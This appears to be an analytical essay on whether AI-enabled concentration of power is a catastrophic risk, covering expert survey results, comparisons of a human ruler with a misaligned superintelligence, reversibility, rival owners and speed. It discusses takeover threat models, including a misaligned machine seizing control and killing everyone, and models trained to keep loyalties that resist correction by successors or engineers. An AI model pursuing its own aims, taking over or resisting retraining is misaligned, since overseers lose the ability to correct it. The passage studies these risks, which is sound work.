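In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki try to state what a claim of catastrophe would have to prove. They distinguish three permanent outcomes: extinction, the collapse of civilisation, and the loss of human influence over the future. Evidence for one stage of a disaster doesn't prove the next. One country may lose its democracy while others keep theirs, and a regime that has lasted 50 years may not last forever.

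They apply this to concentrated power and conclude that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Someone who claims either must explain how the owner's influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. That is a reasonable demand. Past massacres are good evidence of how such influence becomes harmful, but the evidence that correction would fail is thin. It consists of arguments about soldiers, workers and rivals, with no example of a modern state in which machines had removed them all.

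The analysis also divides the probability of a permanent disaster into cases that follow an acute catastrophe and cases that don't. As an invented example, if a violent crisis has a 10 percent chance of happening and humanity has a 90 percent chance of recovering from it, the crisis adds 1 percentage point of permanent risk. A gradual route, in which people hand over decisions until they can't take them back, adds more risk. An owner might take either route, so people who expect deaths as a warning could miss the gradual one.

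Sienicki and Sienicki measure how much influence humans have over the future, but accept that their measure doesn't settle how that influence is divided among people. That gap matters a great deal here. If one man ruled the world through obedient machines, humanity would be in control only in the sense that he is human. Everyone else would have lost as much say as if a machine ruled.

### What 272 experts thought

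Saeri and colleagues asked 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries how severe the risk is, in a three-round Delphi study that ran from September to November 2025. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and could then change their answers.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), over the next five years. Giving the levels 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 points, in that order, would produce a mean severity of 3.45. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". An authoritarian takeover without lock-in counted as severe, one level lower.

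Power centralisation ranked fourth of 24 risks by mean severity, at 3.47. The three above it (dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks) all scored 3.49, so the order means little. The experts gave power centralisation an 18 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, with a margin of about 12 to 25 percent. Among the five most severe risks, only dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks had higher estimates. The experts lowered their estimate for power centralisation to 11 percent if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. With the same precautions, their estimate for AI that pursues its own aims fell from about 17 percent to 9 percent.

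The study's description of power centralisation includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and growing inequality, and a large enough financial loss would count as a catastrophe, so those numbers don't mean that one expert in five expects a coup. Only 80 of the 272 claimed expertise in this risk, and people who study a danger tend to rate it highly. Saeri and colleagues say that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They also note that lock-in may be closer in seriousness to 100 million deaths than to one million, so their scale groups together disasters of very different severity.

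The study is better evidence that specialists don't regard concentrated power as a minor worry. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5 percent included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

### A human ruler or a misaligned machine?

Hardly anyone would choose to live under either. There are good arguments on both sides about which is worse, and the answer affects where money and effort should go.

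A human ruler is likely to keep at least some people alive, if only himself and those he loves, whereas MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone. Someone whose main concern is extinction would therefore consider misalignment the worse outcome. The Effective Altruism Forum post *existential risk is badly named* argues for discussing extinction separately from other permanent losses, because almost every moral view gives reasons to prevent extinction, while the importance of the other losses depends more on one's values.

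A human ruler also has human tastes. Even a selfish one may enjoy music or want to be admired, and may grow kinder with age. 80,000 Hours tentatively suggests that a secure ruler might share enormous wealth with everyone, and that an unusually public-spirited person might take power because the alternatives looked worse. But the people most willing to seize power are unlikely to be the gentlest, and once they have it, they lose any selfish reason to keep their promises.

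A person can want his enemies to suffer, while a machine with strange aims would probably harm people because they were in its way. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in 2020 that sadistic or psychopathic leaders with advanced technology could make the future worse than an empty one. This is the main argument for considering some human rulers worse than a misaligned machine, and its strength depends on how common such people are among those who could gain control of the technology.

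Even a decent ruler would probably be wrong about something important. 80,000 Hours asks what would have happened if the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. The Romans kept slaves and saw little wrong with it. A society in which many people can argue and experiment has some chance of finding such mistakes, but under a single ruler that depends on the ruler wanting to look for them.

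The relative importance of human and machine takeover depends on how good life would be under the human ruler. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of happening, a machine takeover would cause extinction, a good future is worth 100 points, and extinction is worth 0. The risk of machine takeover then lowers the expected value of the future by 10 points. If life under the human ruler would be worth 80, the risk of his takeover lowers it by only 2 points, and the machine deserves far more attention. If life under him would be worth 10, the loss is 9 points and the two risks are nearly equal. If it would be worth less than 0, he is the greater danger. No experiment can determine what life under him would be worth, though studies of what past rulers did once they were secure would help a little.

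### Reversibility

People who see the risk as catastrophic and people who see it as only political would disagree much less if they agreed on whether an AI-supported regime could be undone. Reformers have reversed terrible political wrongs many times, so someone who expects the same methods to work again can reasonably treat opposing such a regime as another political struggle.

Good evidence for that view would include an autocrat who had automated most of his police and still fell to his own officials, or tests in which a model's loyalty faded over several generations of retraining or engineers without special access could reliably remove it. Evidence against it would include a security force that kept working through a general strike, or a model that trained its successors to keep the same loyalty while skilled people tried to change it. A long-lived regime would be weaker evidence than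 it seemed, because some dictatorships have lasted for generations with ordinary police.

### The number of rival owners

Caplan's estimates changed most with the number of countries. He put the chance of lasting world totalitarianism at 5 percent overall, 0.1 percent if the number of independent states doesn't fall over the next thousand years, and 25 percent if only one state is left. These are one economist's guesses, but it is hard to dispute that having fewer states raises the risk, because people under a totalitarian government need outsiders who can help them or at least show that a different society can work.

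Having several owners instead of one doesn't necessarily protect the people they rule. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, three superstates fight one another endlessly, and all three are tyrannies. Rivals may also go to war. 80,000 Hours accepts that a single power would end that risk and could limit the spread of dangerous biological technology, but it doubts that these benefits outweigh the harms, partly because the struggle to become the single power would be so dangerous.

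Whether the risk is catastrophic or only political depends partly on how many months separate the best systems of different companies and countries, whether that gap grows as AI does more of the research, and whether smaller states could defend themselves against a leader's automated forces. A lasting gap of several years would strengthen the case for catastrophe. The case would be much weaker if several democracies could run equally good systems on chips and power stations they controlled.

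### Speed

Speed affects both of the other questions, because institutions that can correct a mistake in ten years may be useless against one that becomes permanent in two. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the last century's events happen ten times as fast, so the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within a day.

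Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that new inventions don't change a society until people use them, and people would still have to redesign the factories. High scores on AI tests are therefore weak evidence on this question. The useful evidence is how much work organisations have handed over to machines: how many patrols an army carries out with no soldiers, how many ministries could keep running if their clerks stayed at home, and how long each change took. If such changes keep taking decades even when the machines are very good, they are right about the politics as well. But voters may get only one chance to object if an army replaces a tenth of its soldiers between one election and the next.
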